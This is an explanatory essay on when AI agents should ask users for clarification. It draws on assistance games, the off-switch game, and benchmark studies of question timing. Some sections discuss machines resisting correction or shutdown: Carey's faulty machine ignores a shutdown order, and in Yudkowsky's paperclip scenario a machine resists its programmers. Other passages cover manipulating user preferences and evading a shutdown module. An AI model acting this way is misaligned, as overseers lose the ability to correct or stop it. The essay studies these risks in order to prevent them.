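- *P*₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and both players know it.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less.

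At each step, the human and the machine both see the state, choose an action, receive the reward and see what the other did. A solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. The machine should help the human get what they want rather than want the same things for itself. For example, if someone wants coffee in the morning, the machine should aim to get them coffee.

Because the human and the machine share a reward, both gain when the human teaches the machine. In an example from the paper, the human makes two office supplies, and the machine then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the machine would take this as a sign of a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.90. If the human makes one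 of each, worth 1.00, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.10 in the second. A machine that assumed people always did what was best for the immediate task would misread someone who was trying to teach it.

This adds two things to a one-off calculation. First, the machine can act in order to learn. For example, it can use the easy-access account and see whether the user shows interest in the deposit.

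Second, the user's silence is evidence of what they want, as is everything they do. Suppose the agent writes that it will open the one-year deposit tomorrow unless the user objects, and it initially estimates a 20% chance that the user will need the cash. If 90% of users who need the cash would see the message and object, silence lowers that chance to 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4%. If only 30% would, silence lowers it to 15%. An agent that treats silence as consent therefore has to consider whether the user read the message.

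Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed to solve them exactly and dropped the assumption that the human acts perfectly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al.) later gave the first provably efficient methods for learning to play when the same two players meet repeatedly.

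### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the simplest case, a single decision. A machine considers an action whose value to the human is *U*, which the human knows but the machine does not. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off.

| The machine's choice | If the human would stop it | If the human would let it go ahead |
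|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A human who never makes mistakes approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Deferring gains 4 because the human prevents an expected loss of that size (0.2 × 20).

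For the general case, let π(*U*) be the probability that the human lets an action of value *U* go ahead. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the expected value. A faultless human has π(*U*) = 1 when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The gain then becomes

Δ = min( P(*U* > 0) E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) E[−*U* | *U* < 0] )

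The first term is the benefit the machine would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. It should therefore defer however confident it is, although the gain from deferring shrinks as its confidence grows. If the chance of harm were 1%, deferring would gain 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which even a small drawback to asking could outweigh.

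The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about *U*. Deferring to someone who pressed the switch at random would be worse than acting at once, just as it was worse to believe a user who replied at random.

An agent that proposes an action and waits is asking for confirmation. The result therefore supports asking the user for a yes or no, but it assumes that the user already knows whether the action is good. A saver who is unaware of the withdrawal penalty does not know this.

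### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, either by stopping a good action or by approving a bad one. Deferring is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*. Acting is still worth 4, so deferring is better only while *e* is below one third. For the savings deposit, which gains $200 or loses $600 with the same probabilities, that threshold is about 43%.

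The two mistakes are not equally bad. If the human approves everything without reading it, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once, but it wastes the human's time. If the human stops everything, deferring is worth nothing.

When an assistant is already fairly confident that its user would want an action, even a small chance of a misleading answer can make asking first the worse choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and deferring to the user is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. In the second case, a chance of only about 1.2% that the user's answer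 is misleading makes it better to book without asking. The answer could be misleading because the assistant mishears the user, or because the user is lying or self-deceived.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the final say. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

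Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) measures how sharply the human's willingness to approve rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and the human's sensitivity to the action's value. The second is how much value the overrides would lose if they were unrelated to *U*. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a machine facing a fallible human will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

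A machine with no idea what its user wants has no basis for choosing what to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that excess uncertainty did more damage when the machine had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion.

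Neth also distinguishes deferring to an answer, which means doing what the human decides, from learning from it. With a 2% error rate in the second hotel case, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel even if the user said no. This is consistent with the rule that free information can't lower expected value, but few users would accept an assistant that asked permission and then ignored the reply, so an agent that asks for confirmation should treat a "no" as final.

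### AssistanceZero: learning a goal from what people do

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block either of them places or removes, and lose one for each mistake.

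A standard trial-and-error training method failed. The researchers think the assistant learned to build almost nothing because the clearest signal early in training was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points. They therefore separated working out the goal from choosing what to do. In their method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible moves.

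The assistant practised with a simulated person, so the researchers needed a realistic one. Simulated builders that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible were too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Builders that only imitated recordings of five people were too slow, finishing at most 71% in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 91%. With this simulated builder, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

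The researchers then tested the assistants with people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

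The assistant could not ask questions in words, so these results are about learning from actions. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since anyone can remove a block. But if an agent opened the deposit and waited for a correction to learn about a saver's need for cash, it would cost the saver $600.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models discourages questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly. The raters usually judge one response at a time, but a clarifying question helps only later in the conversation. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the human reaches the goal, so the model is rewarded for asking questions that help enough to justify the interruption. The argument is plausible, but the Minecraft study did not test it. The researchers compared AssistanceZero only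 with imitation training, because ratings of single moves would have meant little in that game. They propose training language models on whole conversations with simulated users who have a task in mind.

### When the user has no way to correct the machine

Even a person who acts perfectly may be unable to convey a goal through actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

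Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wants the first shape has to place their block at the side. Someone who wants the second can start with either position, so they choose the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is *b*, a block at the side raises it to 2*b* / (1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot completes the second shape with a block at the side. Whenever *b* is below one third, the person has no way to get the first shape.

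The problem disappears if the person and the robot each take the other's reasoning into account. Someone who wants the second shape does best to put their block on top, because nobody who wanted the first shape would do that. A robot that expects this can treat a block at the side as a signal for the first shape. As the person's choices approach perfect rationality, the robot's confidence approaches 100%, whatever it believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

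People use words in a similar way. If a saver asks for "somewhere better for now", the agent should take "for now" as a sign that access matters, because someone content to lock the money up for a year would have little reason to say it. But the saver may have added those words without thinking. Earlier research had questioned this kind of interpretation because it can go wrong when people do not mean to send a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes a robot more responsive to people's actions and so gives them more control. That is reassuring for users who know how the robot will interpret their actions, but others may steer it by accident. Their example also has only two goals and a person who acts almost perfectly. An agent that can talk could more simply ask the saver whether access matters.

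### A wrong model of the user

The off-switch result assumes that the machine has the correct set of possible goals and the correct probability for each. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a machine with a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a large loss as a gain. Under half the possible goals, its action loses the human 50 points. The machine is therefore faulty and its action harmful in 5% of cases, which lowers the human's expected score by 2.5 points. The human can never gain more than 2 points, so the human loses on average.

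The faulty machine ignores an order to shut down even though it is uncertain about the goal, because its action looks good under every goal it considers. A savings agent would behave the same way if a bug made it count the $600 loss as a gain. The deposit would seem best whether or not the user needed the cash, so the agent would see no value in asking. An agent that wrongly believed users answered carelessly half the time would also ignore a careful user's answer.

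One reply, which Carey discusses, is to have the machine test its model first. The machine follows human instructions for a trial period and checks whether it could have predicted them. If it couldn't have, it defers from then on. Carey objects that a machine that can't tell two actions apart may predict the human perfectly and still choose the harmful one.

Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify and works even if the rest of the machine is faulty. In the example, a built-in stop lets the human earn 0.9 points on average. The module fails if the machine can avoid the point where the human could stop it, so the machine must also have no incentive to get around the module. For a savings agent, the bank could hold any transfer above a set amount until the user approved it. That protection would not depend on what the agent believed, but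 it would catch only mistakes that the user could recognise.

Another reply is that a machine should not defer when the human is probably wrong. Neth agrees that this is reasonable if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to save designers from specifying a person's goals correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those goals is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that the result assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may sometimes prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it.

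### A machine that thinks it has learned enough

Uncertainty is a reason to ask only while the machine expects to learn something. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off.

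The machine concludes that blue was wrong, which leaves two of its three theories. If it could only guess between them, it might do better to let the humans take over. But it could also resist them, study people until it had nothing left to learn, and then make whatever it decided they wanted. If none of the three theories was true, it would settle on a wrong answer, and its initial uncertainty would not have made it any easier to correct.

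Russell replied, in an exchange published in the same post, that this could happen only if the designers had ruled out every goal except paperclips and staples. He argued that a machine with a broad range of possible goals would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned, and that if its final estimate were only 0.1% off, it would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen while it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten describes the central disagreement as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

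A more likely problem with everyday agents is that they stop asking. Suppose an agent has managed someone's savings for three years and thinks the person is so unlikely to need the cash that asking isn't worth the interruption. Skipping the question is good service if the estimate is right, since nobody wants to be asked the same thing every year, but if the estimate is wrong, the agent has given up the easiest way to discover the mistake.

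The standard game makes this problem worse by assuming that θ never changes. Users' goals can change when they lose a job or have a child, so an agent should become less certain as its evidence ages, and eventually ask again. Even when it has good reason to no longer ask about something, such as tuition, it should still stop acting when the user tells it to, however sure it is that the user is wrong.

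### People who have not decided what they want

In an assistance game, the human has a goal from the start, but a real person may not. As Astral Codex Ten points out, people want different things at different times, are sometimes wrong about what they want, and may want something but not its consequences. The shopper in *AcCoRD* had no view on carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentioned them.

Russell replies to a related objection that a method for learning what people want is progress even if nobody can write the answer down. Similarly, an algorithm for square roots is much more useful than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a method would almost certainly be simpler than a full description of human preferences, but doubts that anyone knows one that works. The comparison is also limited because, unlike a square root, a preference may not exist until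 the person has seen the options.

Researchers have also changed the model so that the human discovers their own preferences by trying things, and part of the machine's task is to help them do so. If a saver can't say how much they value access to their money, an agent could show what each account would pay if they withdrew it in April. That may be more useful than asking them to rate the importance of access from one to ten.

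A harder problem is that the agent may influence the preference it is trying to learn, as the Canadian advisers seem to have influenced their clients' willingness to take risks. Neth notes that an assistant's proposal may change what the user wants, and that a machine rewarded for satisfying preferences may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. The standard game can't represent this because the machine can't change θ.

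The objection is weaker for much of what an agent needs to know, because the user can check facts such as whether a tuition bill is due in April. The objection applies more to trade-offs, such as how much interest the user would give up to keep their money easy to withdraw. If the user has no settled view on that, the agent can start with the easy-access account and let them find out whether they miss the extra interest.

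## Choosing the moment to ask

An agent that has decided to ask can do so as soon as it reads the request, when it discovers a gap during the work, or just before a step it can't undo.

Asking at the start suits the user best. They have just written the request, so they are probably still at the screen and thinking about the task, and the agent has done no work that their answer could make useless. But the agent also knows least at the start, before it has checked a calendar or read the terms of a deposit.

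If the agent waits to ask until it finds a gap in its instructions, it can describe the specific choice it faces. But by then the user may have turned to something else, and some of the finished work may be based on a wrong guess.

Waiting to ask until just before an irreversible step gives the agent the most time to find the answer itself, and some questions turn out not to matter. But the user may be away by then, which would stall the task. Waiting until after the step is worse. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

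A developer can identify many of these steps in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always roll back what the agent knows by cutting text from the model's context. Reading a bank's terms changes nothing outside the agent, but some payments can't be reversed at a reasonable cost. The paper sorts an agent's actions by how far they can be reversed and gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so the developer knows it before the task begins.

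### How an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, offer a simple model of what waiting costs. Commitment, C(*t*), is the share of the work that already depends on the missing detail when the answer arrives at time *t*. If V(0) is what the answer would have been worth at the start, its value at time *t* satisfies

V(*t*) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

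Their example is an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Suppose the whole task takes 40 actions and the answer would have been worth $100 at the start. After 10 actions that depend on the choice of quarters, the answer is worth at most $100 × (1 − 10/40) = $75, and after 30 it is worth at most $25. It may be worth less, because the agent also has to repair what it has done. (These figures divide by all the actions in the task. Gulati and colleagues divide by the actions taken so far, which would make an agent fully committed after a single dependent step.)

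The model predicts that some kinds of information lose value faster than others. Goals and background knowledge affect nearly every step, so the agent quickly commits to work that depends on its assumptions about them. An input affects only the steps that use it. The agent may not notice a constraint until it has broken it, and making the finished work comply may then take more effort than the information is worth.

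Counting actions works badly when one action matters far more than the rest. In the savings case, an agent might take nine steps to compare accounts and fill in a form, and a tenth to send the money. If the first nine assume that the user won't need the cash, the formula caps the value of an answer at $120 × 0.1 = $12. But the agent can still discard the form, so the answer is worth almost the full $120 until the transfer and very little afterwards. A better measure would weight each action by how hard it is to undo.

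### Supplying the answer at different times

To test the model, Gulati and colleagues controlled when the missing detail arrived. They took 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW*: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 office tasks from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany, and 18 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three sets, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs.

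In one condition the agent had the complete request, and in another it never received the missing detail. In the other five conditions, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. The researchers calculated these percentages from the number of actions the same model took when it had the complete request. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results show how much an answer helped at each point, but not whether an agent would have thought to ask.

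The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task attempted by one model.

| When the detail arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | MCP-Atlas, constraint | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | TheAgentCompany, goal | TheAgentCompany, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
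| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
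| Number of cases | 18 | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 31 | 65 | 50 |

Goal information lost its value fastest on MCP-Atlas. Providing it at 10% worked almost as well as giving a complete request, but at 30% success had fallen to 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, and the models assumed JSON format. A message at 10% asking for CSV, a common spreadsheet format, corrected this. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

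The 10% mark is approximate because MCP-Atlas tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the message arrived after the first action or, in the longest tasks, the second. This is good evidence for settling the goal before starting, but it doesn't show how late an agent can ask in a longer task. The sample is also small, since the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 reflects a change from 14 cases to 9.

Information about inputs lost value more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the tables, and what it learns is still useful if the user answers later.

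On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing constraint made no difference at any point, but the agents failed most of those tasks even with the complete request. On TheAgentCompany, they failed every task with a missing constraint, whatever they were told. Only the SWE-Bench Pro results test the prediction about constraints, and there the benefit of supplying one shrank with delay but never disappeared. Late constraints can still cause errors. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give figures in thousands, and some made rounding errors when converting them. Missing background knowledge accounted for only 17 cases, too few to draw conclusions from.

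A late answer to an important question is usually still worth having. The paper's abstract states that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but on SWE-Bench Pro, information about goals, inputs and constraints helped even when it arrived 90% of the way through the task, possibly because an agent can easily edit code again. The clearest sign of harm is for information about inputs at 90% on MCP-Atlas, and it amounts to about two cases in 28.

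Asking later does waste work, however. On TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues measured the share of actions before the message that the agent did not take when it had the complete request. That share rose from zero when the message came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, since some of the extra exploration was useful.

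Gulati and colleagues also argue that the best moment depends mostly on the task, because different models' results rose and fell together. But they compared success rates, so the agreement may show only that the same tasks are hard for every model.

### When models choose the moment

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues let GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash decide when to ask. Each model completed 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. The prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

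GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and never more than once per session. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents do now.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in half its sessions. The researchers call it an over-clarifier, but every task was missing something, so this was not clearly too often. They also conclude that the models asked about goals too late, but that relies on the MCP-Atlas results. These sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where goal information had not reliably helped at any point. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, which may reflect the quality of their questions or their ability at office work.

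### What an interruption costs the user

A question that an agent asks during its work can interrupt whatever the user is doing by then. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) had 50 people do short tasks such as adding numbers or filling in a form. Half were interrupted mid-task by a news item or a decision about shares, and the other half saw the same items between tasks. Those interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance.

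Bailey and Konstan suggest holding a message for a few seconds, until the person reaches a break. The tasks in their study lasted about half a minute, so a break always came soon, but someone writing a report may not reach one for an hour.

An interruption can cause stress and frustration even when it doesn't slow the work. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 people who were editing documents, watching news clips or searching the web. Interrupting people just after they finished a correction caused less annoyance and frustration than interrupting them while they were typing it, but the timing had no significant effect on how long the work took. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted work faster and just as well, but with more stress, frustration and effort. A developer who counted only lost minutes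 would therefore underestimate the burden a question puts on the user.

Programmers also respond differently to AI assistants at different moments. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions over five days of work. The developers opened 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, when a programmer records a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that came after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits. Of the suggestions made in response to an unclear instruction, they opened 46% and dismissed 23%. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53.3% of 398 unrequested interventions, and 12.1% of the interventions disrupted their work. Interventions did better than average after a programmer had run the program or changed several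 lines.

Both studies concern suggestions, and people may be more patient with a question about work they have delegated. A harder problem is that the agent may reach a break in its task while the user is in the middle of something else. The agent usually can't see what the user is doing, but just after they send the request it can be fairly sure they are thinking about the task. This favours asking questions early and putting any later ones in a single message.

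### Asking while there is other work to do

An agent with other work to do may also gain by asking sooner. In a model by Wang and colleagues, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that old records contain the answer, and one search will show whether they do. The user is available half the time. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the user has to answer in 50% of cases. If it has one more piece of work that doesn't depend on the answer, it should ask at once and do that work while the user replies, searching only if the user is unavailable. The user then has to answer in 75% of cases, but the total penalty, including delay and interruption, is lower than if the agent had searched first. These figures assume particular penalties, but they show why an agent that asks fewer questions isn't necessarily better.

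When several agents share one person, the best order for their questions depends on all of them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer for an urgent task in the records, and a 10% chance for a less urgent task. The person should answer the urgent question first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can help with, they should instead answer the less urgent of the original two, because an agent will probably find the urgent task's answer in the records, leaving the person free for the third task. An agent that doesn't know about the others' questions can't work this out.

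### Mistakes that nobody can repair

Most learning algorithms try different actions and improve from the results, which doesn't work when a single mistake is permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

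Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that asks a mentor for help at a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into so many unrelated regions that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess.

An agent can do much better if the mentor follows a policy from a class simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks fall towards zero. Gulati and colleagues leave this result out when they summarise the paper as a proof that agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe.

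The algorithm goes ahead with a planned action if the mentor chose that action in a similar situation, and otherwise it asks. It also asks at random from time to time to keep learning. The guarantee assumes that if an action is right in one situation, taking it in a similar one adds risk at most proportional to the difference between the two situations.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that the same approach that avoids catastrophe also lets the agent's average reward approach the mentor's, even when some errors are permanent. They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their proven limit on the number of questions grows with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions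 in a million steps with one feature, and about 530,000 with ten. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody knows how to build one.

Asking in unfamiliar situations is still useful before an irreversible step, as long as the agent counts the user as part of the situation. An agent that has opened a thousand fixed deposits may still know nothing about this saver. The mentor in these proofs also knows what to do, but a saver may not know.

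### Grouping early questions and holding the rest

An agent could schedule its questions like this:

1. Read the request and make a few quick searches that change nothing, including the terms of the likely options. In the savings case, these turn up the withdrawal penalty and last April's tuition payment while the user is probably still there.
2. For each question worth asking, note the first step that depends on the answer and what it would cost to undo that step.
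3. Send one message with the questions about the goal and any others that affect most of the work. Include questions that only the user can answer if an irreversible step is sure to depend on them.
4. While waiting, do the work that doesn't depend on the answers and keep looking for them. Withdraw a question if a search settles it.
5. Hold the remaining questions for a checkpoint just before the first step that depends on one of them and would be costly to undo. Ask them together, along with any that have come up since.
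6. Before sending that message, drop the questions that no longer matter. If the user doesn't reply, take a reversible step instead or leave things as they are.

The agent should ask about needing cash in April in its first message, because it already knows that it will have to choose an account. If it later finds only $17,000 in the current account, it can raise that at the checkpoint before the transfer. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The length of the first search is a matter of judgement, since the user may leave if the first question takes several minutes to arrive.

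## Choosing the question and using the answer

An agent can correctly decide to ask, then waste the interruption on a question that sounds sensible but doesn't help. If it asks a saver "What are your savings goals?" and the saver replies "a house, eventually", the agent has learned nothing about April.

The agent should choose a question whose answer would change what it does next. The value-of-information rule requires this, and *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) recommends it too. The user must also be able to answer the question, and its wording must not push them towards a particular reply.

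### Which details matter, and what people can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied these problems in software repair. They took 112 real bug reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six kinds: the error, the expected behaviour, how to implement the fix, outside references, the steps to reproduce the bug, and the software version or environment. They then had a model remove some of this information from complete reports, and a coding agent attempted 700 of the incomplete versions without asking questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

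They used Shapley values to find out which kinds of information mattered most. This method from game theory divides a team's result among its members by averaging what each member adds across all possible groupings of the others. Here the members are the kinds of information, and the result is a prediction of whether the agent succeeds. Information about the error had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and outside references (0.036). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. A plausible explanation is that an error message often names the file where the program failed, which narrows the search, whereas a description of the goal does not.

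Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. This claim is less certain, because their table shows error information missing from 65% of the reports, while their text gives that figure for expected behaviour.

They next had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do:

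| Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|
| Share the error trace | What order do the internal components run in? |
| Which Python version do you have? | Which version would be best? |
| Send a ten-line script that shows the problem | Describe your whole system |
| Run this command and share the output | What would happen if you reorganised the code? |

The complete report is an imperfect stand-in for what a real user knows, because the user might know more than they wrote down or have forgotten some of it.

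As the agent asked more questions, its success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that useless exchanges clutter the text the agent has to work from. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about the most valuable details that users could supply. On 250 reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with an average of 3.0 from CLARITI. With the complete reports it solved 41.6%. GPT-5 and CLARITI differed by only three reports, so they did about equally well, but CLARITI asked fewer questions. A model played the user, so the study doesn't measure how tiresome the extra questions would be for a person.

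### Open questions, choices and drafts

An open question lets the user mention something the agent hadn't thought of, but it takes more effort to answer. In a test with 20 people, *ProCompNav* (2026) found that they took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer open questions and 2.69 seconds to answer yes-or-no questions, and that all 20 preferred yes-or-no. An open question also may not get a detailed reply, since 89% of the open answers in Korean had three words or fewer. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a study of how to gather information from clients, found that when an AI was involved, answers chosen from options were clearer than free text.

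When an agent offers choices, however, it decides what the user gets to consider. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that which options a survey offers, and how it orders and presents them, can sway people's answers. The options may also leave out the right answer. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, tested this on 100 incomplete business planning problems, such as a delivery schedule that doesn't say whether drivers must return to the depot. The agent wrote three options for each question. When the simulated user could also write their own answer, none of the three options fitted in 132 of 1,129 cases, or about 12%.

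With that fourth option, the agent recovered all the important missing facts in 50.6% of runs, compared with 44.7% when the user had to pick the closest of the three. Open questions fell in between, at 47.2%. These differences are modest, and a simulated user doesn't get tired or pick the first option to save time, as a real one might. Even so, offering a few choices plus room for another answer seems a good default. An open question is better when the agent can't guess the likely answers, or when it needs a date or an amount.

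The agent can also show the user a draft plan to correct. This suits people who don't know what they want until they see it, like the shopper who had never heard of carbon-fibre plates. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan before acting. The six everyday tasks included booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Involving people helped repair flawed plans, but on some tasks it made the plan worse, and plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Being involved also took considerable mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions.

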